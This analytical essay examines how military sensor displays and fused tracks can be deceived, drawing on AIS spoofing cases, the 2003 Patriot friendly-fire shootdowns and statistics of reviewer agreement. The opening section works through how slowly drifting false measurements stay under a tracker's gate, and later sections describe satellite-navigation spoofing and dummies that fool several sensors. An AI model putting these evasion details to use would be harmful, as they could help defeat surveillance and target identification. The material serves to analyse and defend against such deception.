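Gating works well against sudden jumps in position but much less well against gradual shifts. For example, a simple filter tracking a stationary object might estimate only position, so that its prediction is always its last estimate. Its gain is 0.5 and its gate is 150 metres. An opponent has replaced the object's real measurements with false ones. The gate would reject an immediate jump to a position 1,200 metres away, but the opponent places each false measurement only 20 metres farther out than the one before.

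| Update | False measurement | Mismatch with prediction | Track after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 20 m | 10 m |
| 2 | 40 m | 30 m | 25 m |
| 3 | 60 m | 35 m | 42.5 m |
| 4 | 80 m | 37.5 m | 61 m |
| 10 | 200 m | 40 m | 180 m |
| 60 | 1,200 m | 40 m | 1,180 m |

The mismatch settles at the drift divided by the gain, 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40 metres. This is below the gate's 150-metre limit, so the gate never rejects anything. After 60 updates, the track is about 1,180 metres from the object. An opponent who knew the settings could make the data drift almost four times as fast, because any step below 75 metres keeps the mismatch under the limit.

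The reviewer sees a symbol moving smoothly across the map. If updates come every 10 seconds, it moves at 2 metres a second for ten minutes, about the speed of a slow jog. On a map 100 kilometres wide and 2,000 pixels across, the symbol moves one pixel every 25 seconds.

Software could check for a mismatch that always points the same way, since random errors on a stationary object should average out to zero, but this test can't distinguish deception from ordinary movement. An object that really moved at 2 metres a second would produce the same 40 metres. A filter that also estimates velocity makes the deception harder to detect, because its estimate settles on the false speed and the mismatch shrinks towards zero.

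The reviewer's best protection here is knowing what the object is. The reviewer can reject a track that shows a lighthouse moving, but a track that shows a parked missile launcher driving off could well be real.

### Whether a second sensor helps

People usually argue that fusion makes this sort of attack much harder, because the opponent has to deceive several sensors in the same way at the same time. The example partly supports this. Suppose a second sensor keeps reporting the true position, and the software gives the average of the two measurements to the same filter. The track now follows the false measurements at half their speed and falls farther and farther behind them. At the fourteenth update, the gate rejects the false measurement, which is 160 metres from the prediction, but still accepts the true one, which is 120 metres away. The track returns to the object, and the false measurements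 start a second track that moves away from it.

The result changes if the honest sensor loses the object for the first nine updates, perhaps because of heavy rain. By then the false measurements have moved the track 160 metres. When the honest sensor detects the object again, its first measurement falls outside the gate, and each later one is farther out, so the software treats them as clutter. These true detections may start a new track, but that track begins as an unknown, while the false track keeps the object's old identity.

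*Drift with Devil* (2020) reports a similar effect in a real fusion program, which estimates a self-driving car's position by combining satellite navigation with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. In a simulated attack, the researchers falsified only the satellite positions. During some stretches of driving, the position error grew exponentially, by a fitted factor of at least 1.3 a step. At that rate, an error of 20 centimetres grows to nearly 3 metres in ten steps. The growth was very similar when the researchers removed the lidar altogether, so the false source dominated the result. They call this the take-over effect and say it defeats the purpose of combining several sources.

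The car was estimating its own position, whereas a military tracker estimates the position of something else. An air-defence track also has far more room for error than a car, which is off the road or in the wrong lane after drifting 3 metres. Still, both kinds of program weigh new measurements against a prediction. The take-over happened only in some stretches, so an attacker would need good timing or luck. Independent sensors make deception harder only while the software keeps using all of them. A reviewer would learn more from an alert that one sensor's reports have started to fall outside the gate than from another decimal place in the track's position.

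### Positions that ships and aircraft send out

Some of the most precise data in a fused picture come from the objects being tracked. International law requires larger ships to carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. AIS messages typically give a ship's name, location, speed and course, according to SeafoodSource's *Global Fishing Watch, SkyTruth warn of vessels falsifying coordinates*. Aircraft broadcast similar data through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), including their position about twice a second. Ordinary messages in both systems do not include proof of who sent them.

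A fusion program treats such a message as a detection that comes with an identity attached. It may also give the message too much weight, because a sender who lies about the position can lie about the accuracy as well. Suppose a radar track has a standard deviation of 90 metres and a broadcast has a stated accuracy of 10 metres. The gain is 90² ÷ (90² + 10²), or about 0.99, so the track moves almost all the way to the broadcast position. The gate still limits each move to about 270 metres, but the sender can move the track repeatedly.

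False AIS positions can arise in three ways. A ship's crew can set its transponder to send them. Somebody else can transmit messages in the ship's name or insert them into the network that collects AIS reports. Or an opponent can deceive the ship's navigation receiver, in which case an honest crew with a working transponder broadcasts the wrong position.

In the third route, the opponent imitates navigation satellites. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites, and an error of a millionth of a second in one signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by 300 metres. A false signal that starts in step with the real one and then slowly shifts can move the receiver's calculated position away from its true position, as in the drift example.

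Spoofed satellite navigation can affect many tracks at once. If a warship's own receiver is a kilometre out, the ship will plot every radar contact a kilometre from its true position, although the distances between contacts will look right. AIS and ADS-B normally depend on satellite navigation too, so they don't provide an independent check. People can usually detect a single spoofing transmitter because every receiver that accepts its signals computes the same position, so a dozen ships may appear on top of one another, or inland.

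### Warships that were somewhere else

People discovered the best-documented false ship tracks by comparing sources. *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (2021), by the environmental group SkyTruth, describes how analysts kept noticing ship tracks in impossible places, such as Antarctica and the Utah desert. At first they could not tell whether the cause was faulty equipment, misuse by crews or outside interference.

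Global Fishing Watch (2021), which monitors ships from AIS data, reports that nine Swedish Navy vessels appeared on AIS to be out on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021. The Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter covered the story, and the navy confirmed that the positions were false. The navy could check this easily because it knew where its own ships were.

Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked with both groups, later found false positions for nearly a hundred ships, almost all military, from more than a dozen countries. One was an American warship that seemed to be heading for Russian-controlled waters. Bergman said in a broadcast carried by KENW (2021) that somebody had put considerable effort into making the tracks plausible. A reviewer who looked only at the shape of each track would have had little reason to doubt it.

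Comparing shore and satellite data exposed the false tracks. According to Engadget, all the false data came from AIS receivers on shore, while satellites showed the ships' real positions. A sailing-forum post, *Interesting story about faked AIS signals involving warships*, quotes WIRED as reporting that satellites picked up civilian ships near the supposed warships. If the warships had been transmitting, the satellites should have picked them up too. Bergman therefore thinks somebody made the messages in simulation software and copied them into the data stream without sending any radio signal. Engadget says analysts saw signs of a common perpetrator, possibly Russia, but nobody has established who it was.

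In another case, the Russian-flagged tanker Kapitan Schemilkin sent out its own false positions. SeafoodSource reports that the coordinates lacked the small variations in course and speed that a real ship shows. The antennas that received the messages were also well out of range of the supposed position, which is a strong clue because AIS radio travels roughly in straight lines. Two antennas can reach each other over the sea at up to about 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. For a ship's antenna at 25 metres and a shore antenna at 100, the limit is about 62 kilometres. Unusual weather can extend the range, so one distant reception proves little, but weather would not easily explain a week of them.

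Such forgeries may be getting more elaborate. Global Fishing Watch found that in late February 2023, four tankers broadcast complicated false tracks in the western Black Sea while the ships were hundreds of miles away.

The false warships appeared in the data that supplies public tracking websites. A navy would normally have radar and other sources to compare with AIS, so these cases don't show that a combat system would have accepted the tracks. The useful evidence was in details that a track symbol on a display leaves out, such as which antenna received the message.

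### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Fused pictures can fail in the same way without deliberate deception. Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, and these cases are good examples because several inquiries examined what the crews saw.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the aircraft began its descent, its flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. They sent an IFF query, got no reply, and fired.

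The computer had already used the lack of an IFF reply to classify the track, so when the crew queried again and got no reply, this was largely the same evidence rather than an independent check. The British board of inquiry concluded that a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the classification. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircrew didn't know.

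The crew could in principle have checked other things. All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it, and a power failure might have silenced that reply too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that access to this picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Waiting might also have been enough, because the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

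Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front mistook the same aircraft for a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the military's summary, which says the matching reports left the operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The centre ordered two missiles fired.

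Their confidence would have been reasonable if the reports had been independent, but *Machine Failing* gives a reason to think they were not. When Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks", false trajectories that looked like those of ballistic missiles. If this happened, the second battery helped cause the error, and its agreement was very weak evidence that the track was real. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, cautions that there is often too little data to determine the exact causes.

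A useful cross-check would have come from a different kind of system, such as a radar aircraft or a ship. The board found that the links between such systems, and the ability to match their tracks, were "simply not there", and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

### What the inquiries made of it

The American and British accounts of the Tornado differ in emphasis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US command's investigation blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed its rules. The British board listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors. The first was the classification criteria, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have fitted the threat from Iraq more closely.

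Bode and Watts note that if a target profile is too precise, the system may fail to recognise a real missile that flies slightly slower or from another angle. An opponent who learned the profile's limits could also plan a flight just outside them.

The large number of friendly aircraft made mistakes much more likely. By the Defense Science Board's count, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties, but those two shootdowns made up 18% of the 11 American engagements, a rate the US Army considered unacceptable. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 4,500, the crews would have seen about as many false missiles as real ones.

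Hawley reviewed the accidents for the Army Research Laboratory in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Operational tests before the accidents had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers had not fully fixed the problem and crews had not been trained on it. The general who asked for the review worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what the Army had trained them to do. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had weakened.

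The inquiries agreed less about the remedy. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control. *Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information with which to overrule the system. This seems right for the F/A-18, since all the information the crews could consult agreed, but it is less convincing for the Tornado. A crew that knew about the misclassifications and had permission to wait might have held fire long enough to see the label change, at the risk of losing the battery if the missile was real.

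Taking the firing decision away from the battery causes delays. Bode and Watts report that after the shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get specific authorisation from the Air Force's controlling authority before firing. Hawley later wrote that this took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission.

Such accidents still happen despite better networks. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, like those Houthi forces had been firing at the group. The jet's crew saw the cruiser's missile climb and at first assumed it was aimed at a Houthi drone or missile. The Navy's investigation, released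 a year later, blamed a rapid series of missteps and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

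## What a rendering alone can and cannot establish

A real tank, a metal dummy, a jammer's false echo and an edited image file can all put the same picture in front of a reviewer. The deception enters at a different point in each case, so it helps to divide the reviewer's task into four questions:

1. Does the label fit the picture?
2. Does the picture faithfully show the recorded data?
3. Did the data come from the scene by the sensor's normal physics?
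4. Is the object what it appears to be?

Suppose the picture shows a tank. If the classifier outputs "bus", the label doesn't fit the picture. If an opponent pasted the tank into the finished image, the label "tank" fits, but the picture doesn't match the radar's stored samples. If a jammer created the tank, the picture and the samples match, but some of the signal the radar recorded didn't bounce off anything in the field. If the tank is a dummy, the radar and the software have worked properly, but a reviewer who takes it for a real tank is wrong.

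Sensors that only receive signals fit this scheme less neatly. A radar is designed to receive echoes of its own pulse, so a transmitted copy is an abnormal input. A hydrophone picks up any sound in the water, including a decoy's, so an acoustic decoy deceives people about the object, not about how the data arose. A radio that impersonates another radio does the same.

The table gives what a reviewer can answer from the display alone.

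| Display | Does the label fit the picture? | Does the picture show the recorded data? | Did the data come from the scene normally? | Is the object what it appears to be? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Usually, if the object is large and clear | No | Sometimes, if shadows or perspective are wrong | Only if the disguise is poor |
| SAR chip | Often with training, hardly at all without | No | Sometimes, if the shadow is missing or misplaced | Only if the dummy is poor |
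| Spectrogram | For broad labels such as "voice", but not for similar modulations or individual radios | No | Rarely | No |
| Sonar display with sound | Partly, because a propeller count can rule labels out | No | Rarely | Sometimes, if a decoy lacks the right machinery tones |
| Track symbol | No, because the symbol is the label | No | Only if the movement is impossible | No |

A reviewer who has only the rendered image can't check it against the recorded data. A visible seam around a vehicle is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether somebody altered the data or only the image.

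For most of the "sometimes" entries, a rendering can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. For example, a misplaced shadow is strong evidence that something is wrong, but a correct one proves little.

### The lowest possible error

There is a mathematical limit on how well anyone can tell real cases from manipulated ones by looking at renderings. Suppose the two are equally likely. Real cases produce renderings with a distribution P, which gives the probability of each possible picture, and manipulated cases produce them with a distribution Q. The lowest possible error rate is

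½(1 − TV(P, Q))

where TV is the total variation distance. To find it, take any collection of possible pictures and compare the probability that a real case produces one of them with the probability that a manipulated case does. TV is the largest difference that any collection gives. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no picture can come from both.

The formula follows from counting the two kinds of mistake. A reviewer has to choose some collection A of pictures to call manipulated. They will be wrong about a real case with probability P(A) and about a manipulated case with probability 1 − Q(A). Their average error is therefore

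½[P(A) + 1 − Q(A)] = ½[1 − (Q(A) − P(A))]

which is lowest when Q(A) − P(A) is as large as possible, and that largest value is TV. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024), which uses the result to study watermarks in computer-generated text, calls it Le Cam's lemma. The best choice of A is every picture that is at least as likely under Q as under P.

For example, suppose the only useful clue in a SAR chip is the shadow behind the vehicle, and that it appears with these invented probabilities:

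| | Black shadow | Grey shadow | No visible shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real vehicle | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Jammer's false vehicle | 20% | 30% | 50% |

The best rule is to call the vehicle false if the shadow is grey or missing. This rule is wrong for 30% of real vehicles and 20% of false ones, an average of 25%. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the formula ½(1 − TV) also gives 25%.

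Suppose the screen's contrast setting makes grey shadows look black. Real vehicles then appear to have a shadow 90% of the time and false ones 50%, so TV falls to 0.4 and the lowest error rises to 30%. If the setting had made grey shadows disappear, TV would have stayed at 0.5, because the best rule already treats grey and missing shadows alike. If the software crops the shadow out of the chip, the two distributions become identical and the reviewer can do no better than chance. The same happens if an opponent changes only the phase and the display shows only magnitude.

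Processing can lower TV but never raise it, as *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) derives for two equally likely possibilities. Someone with the original pictures could run the same processing themselves, so any way of sorting the processed pictures was already available to them. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) states a version of the rule that also covers processing with a random element. Sharpening, colouring or enlarging a picture may help a person notice a difference that was already there, but it can't add evidence that the data lacked.

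Perfect detection requires the distributions of genuine pictures (P) and forged pictures (Q) to have essentially no pictures in common, according to the textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023). An opponent has every reason to make them overlap. The formula also assumes that the observer knows both P and Q and uses them optimally. A reviewer may know roughly what genuine pictures look like, but the opponent chooses Q and can change it after learning which clues the reviewer relies on. People also miss differences that exist. For example, a forged scan could contain a statistical trace that perfectly distinguishes it from genuine scans but that no radiologist can see.

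Manipulated cases may also be rare. If only 1% of the vehicles in the example are false, a vehicle without a shadow is still more likely to be real. Real vehicles without shadows appear in 9.9% of all chips, and false vehicles without shadows appear in 0.5%. The chance that a vehicle without a shadow is false is therefore 0.5 ÷ 10.4, or about 5%, which is almost five times the 1% chance for vehicles overall.

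### What the limit leaves open

The limit applies to judgments made from the rendering alone, and a reviewer often knows other things. Suppose real and false tanks look identical, but a flood has cut off the field in 10% of the cases where the tank is real and 60% of those where it is false. A reviewer who knows whether the field is cut off can use that 50-point difference to reduce the lowest possible error rate from 50% to 25%. Adding context cannot raise the lowest possible error rate, because the reviewer can ignore it. But the opponent may control the context too, for instance by driving a truck up and down to leave tracks.

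A reviewer can also judge a batch of images more accurately than a single image. Suppose an odd feature appears in 10% of genuine images and 20% of manipulated ones. The lowest possible error rate on a single image is 45%. If the reviewer has 100 independent images and knows that either all or none are manipulated, they can reduce the error rate to about 8% by calling the batch manipulated when at least 15 images have the feature. The radio tests on batches of signals relied on the same effect.

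A reviewer who can't detect manipulation can still catch a wrong label. Detecting manipulation means telling altered pictures of tanks from clean ones, which may be impossible. To reject the label "bus", the reviewer only has to tell pictures of tanks from pictures of buses, and these hardly overlap. As long as the altered pictures still look like tanks, TV can be close to 0 between clean and altered tanks but close to 1 between tanks and buses.

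### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a reviewer has a hit rate of 0.71 and a false-alarm rate of 0.273, the averages for the Israeli analysts whose recogniser was right 80% of the time. If there is a 50% chance that an object is a target, and the reviewer says "target", the probability becomes

0.71 ÷ (0.71 + 0.273) = 72%

Further judgements are easier to follow as odds. The first judgement multiplies the odds by 0.71 ÷ 0.273, or 2.6, which raises them from 1:1 to 2.6:1. A second, independent judgement of the same quality multiplies them by 2.6 again, to about 6.8:1, which is a probability of 87%. If the second reviewer merely repeats the first one's answer, the probability stays at 72%.

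Two reviewers are independent here if, once you know whether the object is a target, hearing the first reviewer's answer doesn't help you predict the second's. Reviewers can lack this independence even if they never talk to each other, for example if the same bright reflection misleads them both.

If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer half the time and judges independently the other half, the probability of a target when they agree is 78%, which is between the values for full copying and full independence. If the second reviewer independently says "not a target", the two judgements almost cancel and the probability goes back to 51%. A reviewer who always copies never disagrees, so cannot give this warning.

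These figures depend on the starting probability. If only one suspected object in ten is a target, one reviewer's "target" judgement raises the probability to 22%, and a second, independent one raises it to 43%, so the object is still more likely to be something else.

Even a small chance of a failure that affects every test can limit how strongly their agreement supports a conclusion. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows this with an imaginary Roman pot that is either British or Italian. A laboratory test for British clay is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones, but in 1% of pots an additive makes the test positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot came from. Confidence that the pot is British peaks after five positive tests, then falls back towards 50% because further positive tests make the additive more likely.

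The same model works for reviewers. Suppose that in 1% of cases a hidden fault in the picture makes each reviewer say "target" with a probability of 90%, whether or not there is one. With the hit and false-alarm rates above, the probability of a target becomes:

| Reviewers who all say "target" | No shared failure | 1% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 87% | 86% |
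| 5 | 99% | 96% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 65% |

Unanimity becomes suspicious because these reviewers are expected to miss 29% of real targets. Twenty of them would very rarely all report a real target, so the fault becomes a more likely explanation. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court to acquit a defendant it had unanimously found guilty of a capital crime.

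The table assumes that the hidden fault shared by the reviewers is equally common with and without a target. An opponent who creates false tanks will mostly do so where there are no real ones. If every hidden fault came from such a fake, the probability of a target would fall towards zero as the number of unanimous judgements grew. In practice a commander is unlikely to have 20 reviewers, and with two or three the shared fault makes little difference unless it is much more common than 1%.

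### Agreement between different instruments

When two people review the same picture, any fault in it affects them both. Two instruments that work on different physical principles share fewer faults. *Microscopes*, a 1983 book chapter by the philosopher Ian Hacking that followed a 1981 article, makes the best-known case for trusting such instruments when they agree.

His example is the small dots that appear in blood platelets under an electron microscope. The dots could have been real structures or artefacts of the microscope. To find out, researchers mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them with the electron microscope. They then stained the platelets with a fluorescent dye and photographed them with a light microscope. The letters let them find the same piece of cell in both sets of pictures, and the dots were in the same places.

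One microscope records electrons that pass through the specimen, and the other records light that the dye gives off. Hacking argues that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if such different processes kept producing the same arrangement of dots when the dots weren't in the cell. The scientist in charge had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes of examining the pictures.

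Hacking calls agreement an excellent but not conclusive reason for belief. He adds that nobody needs to know what the dots are to conclude that they are real. His argument therefore addresses whether data came from the scene by normal physics, and leaves open what the object is. Radar and infrared readings of a good dummy tank can agree, and correctly show that something large, metallic and warm is standing in the field, without establishing whether it is a tank.

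He also thinks people learn to trust a microscope by doing things with it, such as injecting fluid into a cell and watching the needle go in. A reviewer can rarely do anything comparable. Sending a sonar pulse or calling an aircraft on the radio comes closest, because the reviewer can then see how the object responds.

In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (2001) suggests thinking of a microscope as an engine that creates new images, rather than as a window onto things too small to see. He compares these images to rainbows, which many people can see and photograph even though there is no coloured arch in the sky. People can check a tree's reflection in water against the tree itself, but he says they only assume that a microscope's image corresponds to an object in the same way. In an earlier reply to Hacking, he argued that the pictures from two microscopes may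 agree because people adjusted one until its pictures matched the other's.

Seager (1995), in *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality*, judged van Fraassen's reply to Hacking "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying", and set out to strengthen it. *Experience generalized* instead criticises Hacking for asking whether people really see through a microscope. On this view, evidence gets its authority from an unbroken physical connection to the object, and that connection need not include human senses.

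Van Fraassen's general doubt matters less for a reviewer than for a biologist, because somebody could in principle walk up to a tank. His point about adjustment still applies. If engineers train a sonar classifier on labels from ships' AIS broadcasts, its agreement with AIS partly reflects that training.

Researchers also dispute whether using a second instrument is always better than repeating a test with the first. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found cases where repeated results from one instrument support a hypothesis more strongly than results from several independent ones. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of working perfectly, and otherwise reports "target" at random one time in five. If the initial probability of a target is 50%, two "target" reports from one such instrument raise it to 88%, while one report from each of two instruments raises it to 84%. The repeated result raises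 the probability more because a random instrument would seldom report "target" twice, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument works.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects to treating unreliable sources as random and models them as systematically biased instead. Suppose a faulty instrument always gives the same report, with a one-in-five chance that it is "target" and otherwise "not a target". Two reports from the same instrument then give only 69%, while reports from two instruments still give 84%. Claveau found that even in his model more independence doesn't always give stronger support, but Claveau and Grenier note that the exceptions occur only when the sources are very probably unreliable.

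The biased model suits deception better, because a dummy tank that fooled a sensor once will still be there on the next pass and will probably fool it again.

### An opponent who fakes both

Hacking's argument works only if nobody has arranged for the two instruments to agree. He says that to doubt the lettered grid you would need to believe in "a malign Cartesian demon of the microscope", a being intent on deceiving you. A military opponent is much less powerful than such a demon but does want to deceive the reviewer, and may have deliberately made two sensors match.

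Research on self-driving cars shows that one object can defeat different kinds of sensor. Many of these cars combine cameras with lidar, on the assumption that an attacker can't fool both at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a program that shaped a 3D-printed object so that the car's software would detect it with neither sensor. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the researchers tested printed objects with real cameras and lidar. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey, describes a later object designed to fool radar as well. The object has a smooth metal surface to deflect the radar signal, a coloured patch to fool the camera, and reflective properties that interfere with the lidar.

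These attacks make detection software miss an object that still appears in the camera's photograph, where a person might well see it. Both programs report that nothing is there, although the pictures they processed do not both show an empty scene. Hacking was writing about pictures, so his argument does not cover agreement between the programs' outputs.

A dummy can make the pictures agree as well. Suppose radar and an infrared camera each recognise a real tank 90% of the time, and the object is equally likely to be a tank or a dummy. A dummy with metal plates but no heater might pass on radar 90% of the time and on infrared 10%. If both sensors indicate a tank, the probability that it is real is then

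0.9 × 0.9 ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 90%

If every dummy also has a heater and passes the infrared check 90% of the time, the same agreement leaves the probability at 50%. If half of them have heaters, the probability is 64%. The sensors measure different things in all three cases, but their agreement is weaker evidence the more often the opponent fakes both signals.

### Raw data, another angle and another sensor

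Someone who doubts a picture could ask for the raw data, a second look from another angle, or a reading from a different kind of sensor. These test different things, so their ranking depends on what kind of deception the reviewer suspects.

Rebuilding the picture from protected raw data is the best test for an edited image, but a match proves less than a mismatch. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a tank is real, a 25% chance that it was edited into the image, and a 25% chance that it came from a jammer or dummy. A match rules out editing but not a jammer or dummy, so the probability that the tank is real rises only to 67%.

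A jammer's signal is hard to recognise even in raw data, because modern jammers replay pulses almost perfectly from a digital radio frequency memory. Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, model what the radar receives as a sum of real and false echoes plus noise. In this model, each echo has a strength, delay, frequency shift and phase, and nothing in its form marks it as false. *Anti-jamming Method for SAR Using Joint Waveform Modulation and Azimuth Mismatched Filtering* (2023) describes the jamming signal as basically the same as a real target's.

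The replay may still leave a trace. A digital memory can store only a limited number of phases, so it rounds the signal's phase to the nearest one. Calatrava and colleagues report that this rounding leaves artefacts in the signal's spectrum that could help to expose the replay. With eight phases, for example, the memory rounds to the nearest 45°, and when it replays a pure tone, the strongest unwanted tone is about 17 decibels weaker than the intended one. More phases make the trace fainter, and only someone with the samples could look for it directly.

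Observing a false target from a second angle can reveal that it has no fixed position. Suppose a jammer's delay adds 150 metres to the apparent distance. A radar to the north would show the false target 150 metres south of the jammer, and a radar to the west would show it 150 metres east. Those positions are about 210 metres apart, whereas both radars would show a real tank in the same place. Calatrava and colleagues treat detection with several receivers as a separate category because there is so much research on it. They also describe jammers that cooperate to deceive networks of radars, so consistent positions don't rule out jamming.

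Viewing the target from a second angle also weakens attacks that use reflectors. Lemeire and colleagues found that a single reflector fooled a classifier 99.2% of the time when they assumed the angle was known exactly, but only 47.3% of the time when it could be off by up to 45°. Their four-reflector attack fooled the classifier 69.1% of the time across all angles. It would fool the classifier at both of two angles 48% of the time if its successes were independent, and 69% of the time if they always occurred together. A dummy tank with the right shape, however, could look convincing from any angle.

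A second look has to be a new observation. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) uses a generative model to turn a single SAR chip into views of the target from other angles. Adversarial perturbations don't carry over consistently to these views, so the method may help a classifier. But the views are all computed from one chip, so they can't increase the total variation distance between real and manipulated cases. A reviewer who counted five convincing synthetic views as five looks would make the same mistake as a tracker that counts a forwarded report twice.

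A different sensor is usually the best evidence against a deception that affects only one kind of signal. A radar jammer doesn't create a tank in an infrared picture, and editing a radar file doesn't change the infrared file. But the second sensor must also distinguish targets from other objects well. Suppose it labels 55% of targets and 45% of other objects as targets. Even if it is fully independent, a matching result raises the reviewer's 72% only to 76%. A skilled second reviewer who copies half the time would raise it to 78%. Sensors may also share an input, such as satellite navigation.

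A well-made dummy with metal plates and a heater can pass all three checks. The raw data will match the picture, the dummy will be in the same place from every angle, and the infrared camera will record real heat. A closer inspection, for example by a patrol, could show that it is a dummy, but there may be no safe way to get near it before someone has to decide what to do.
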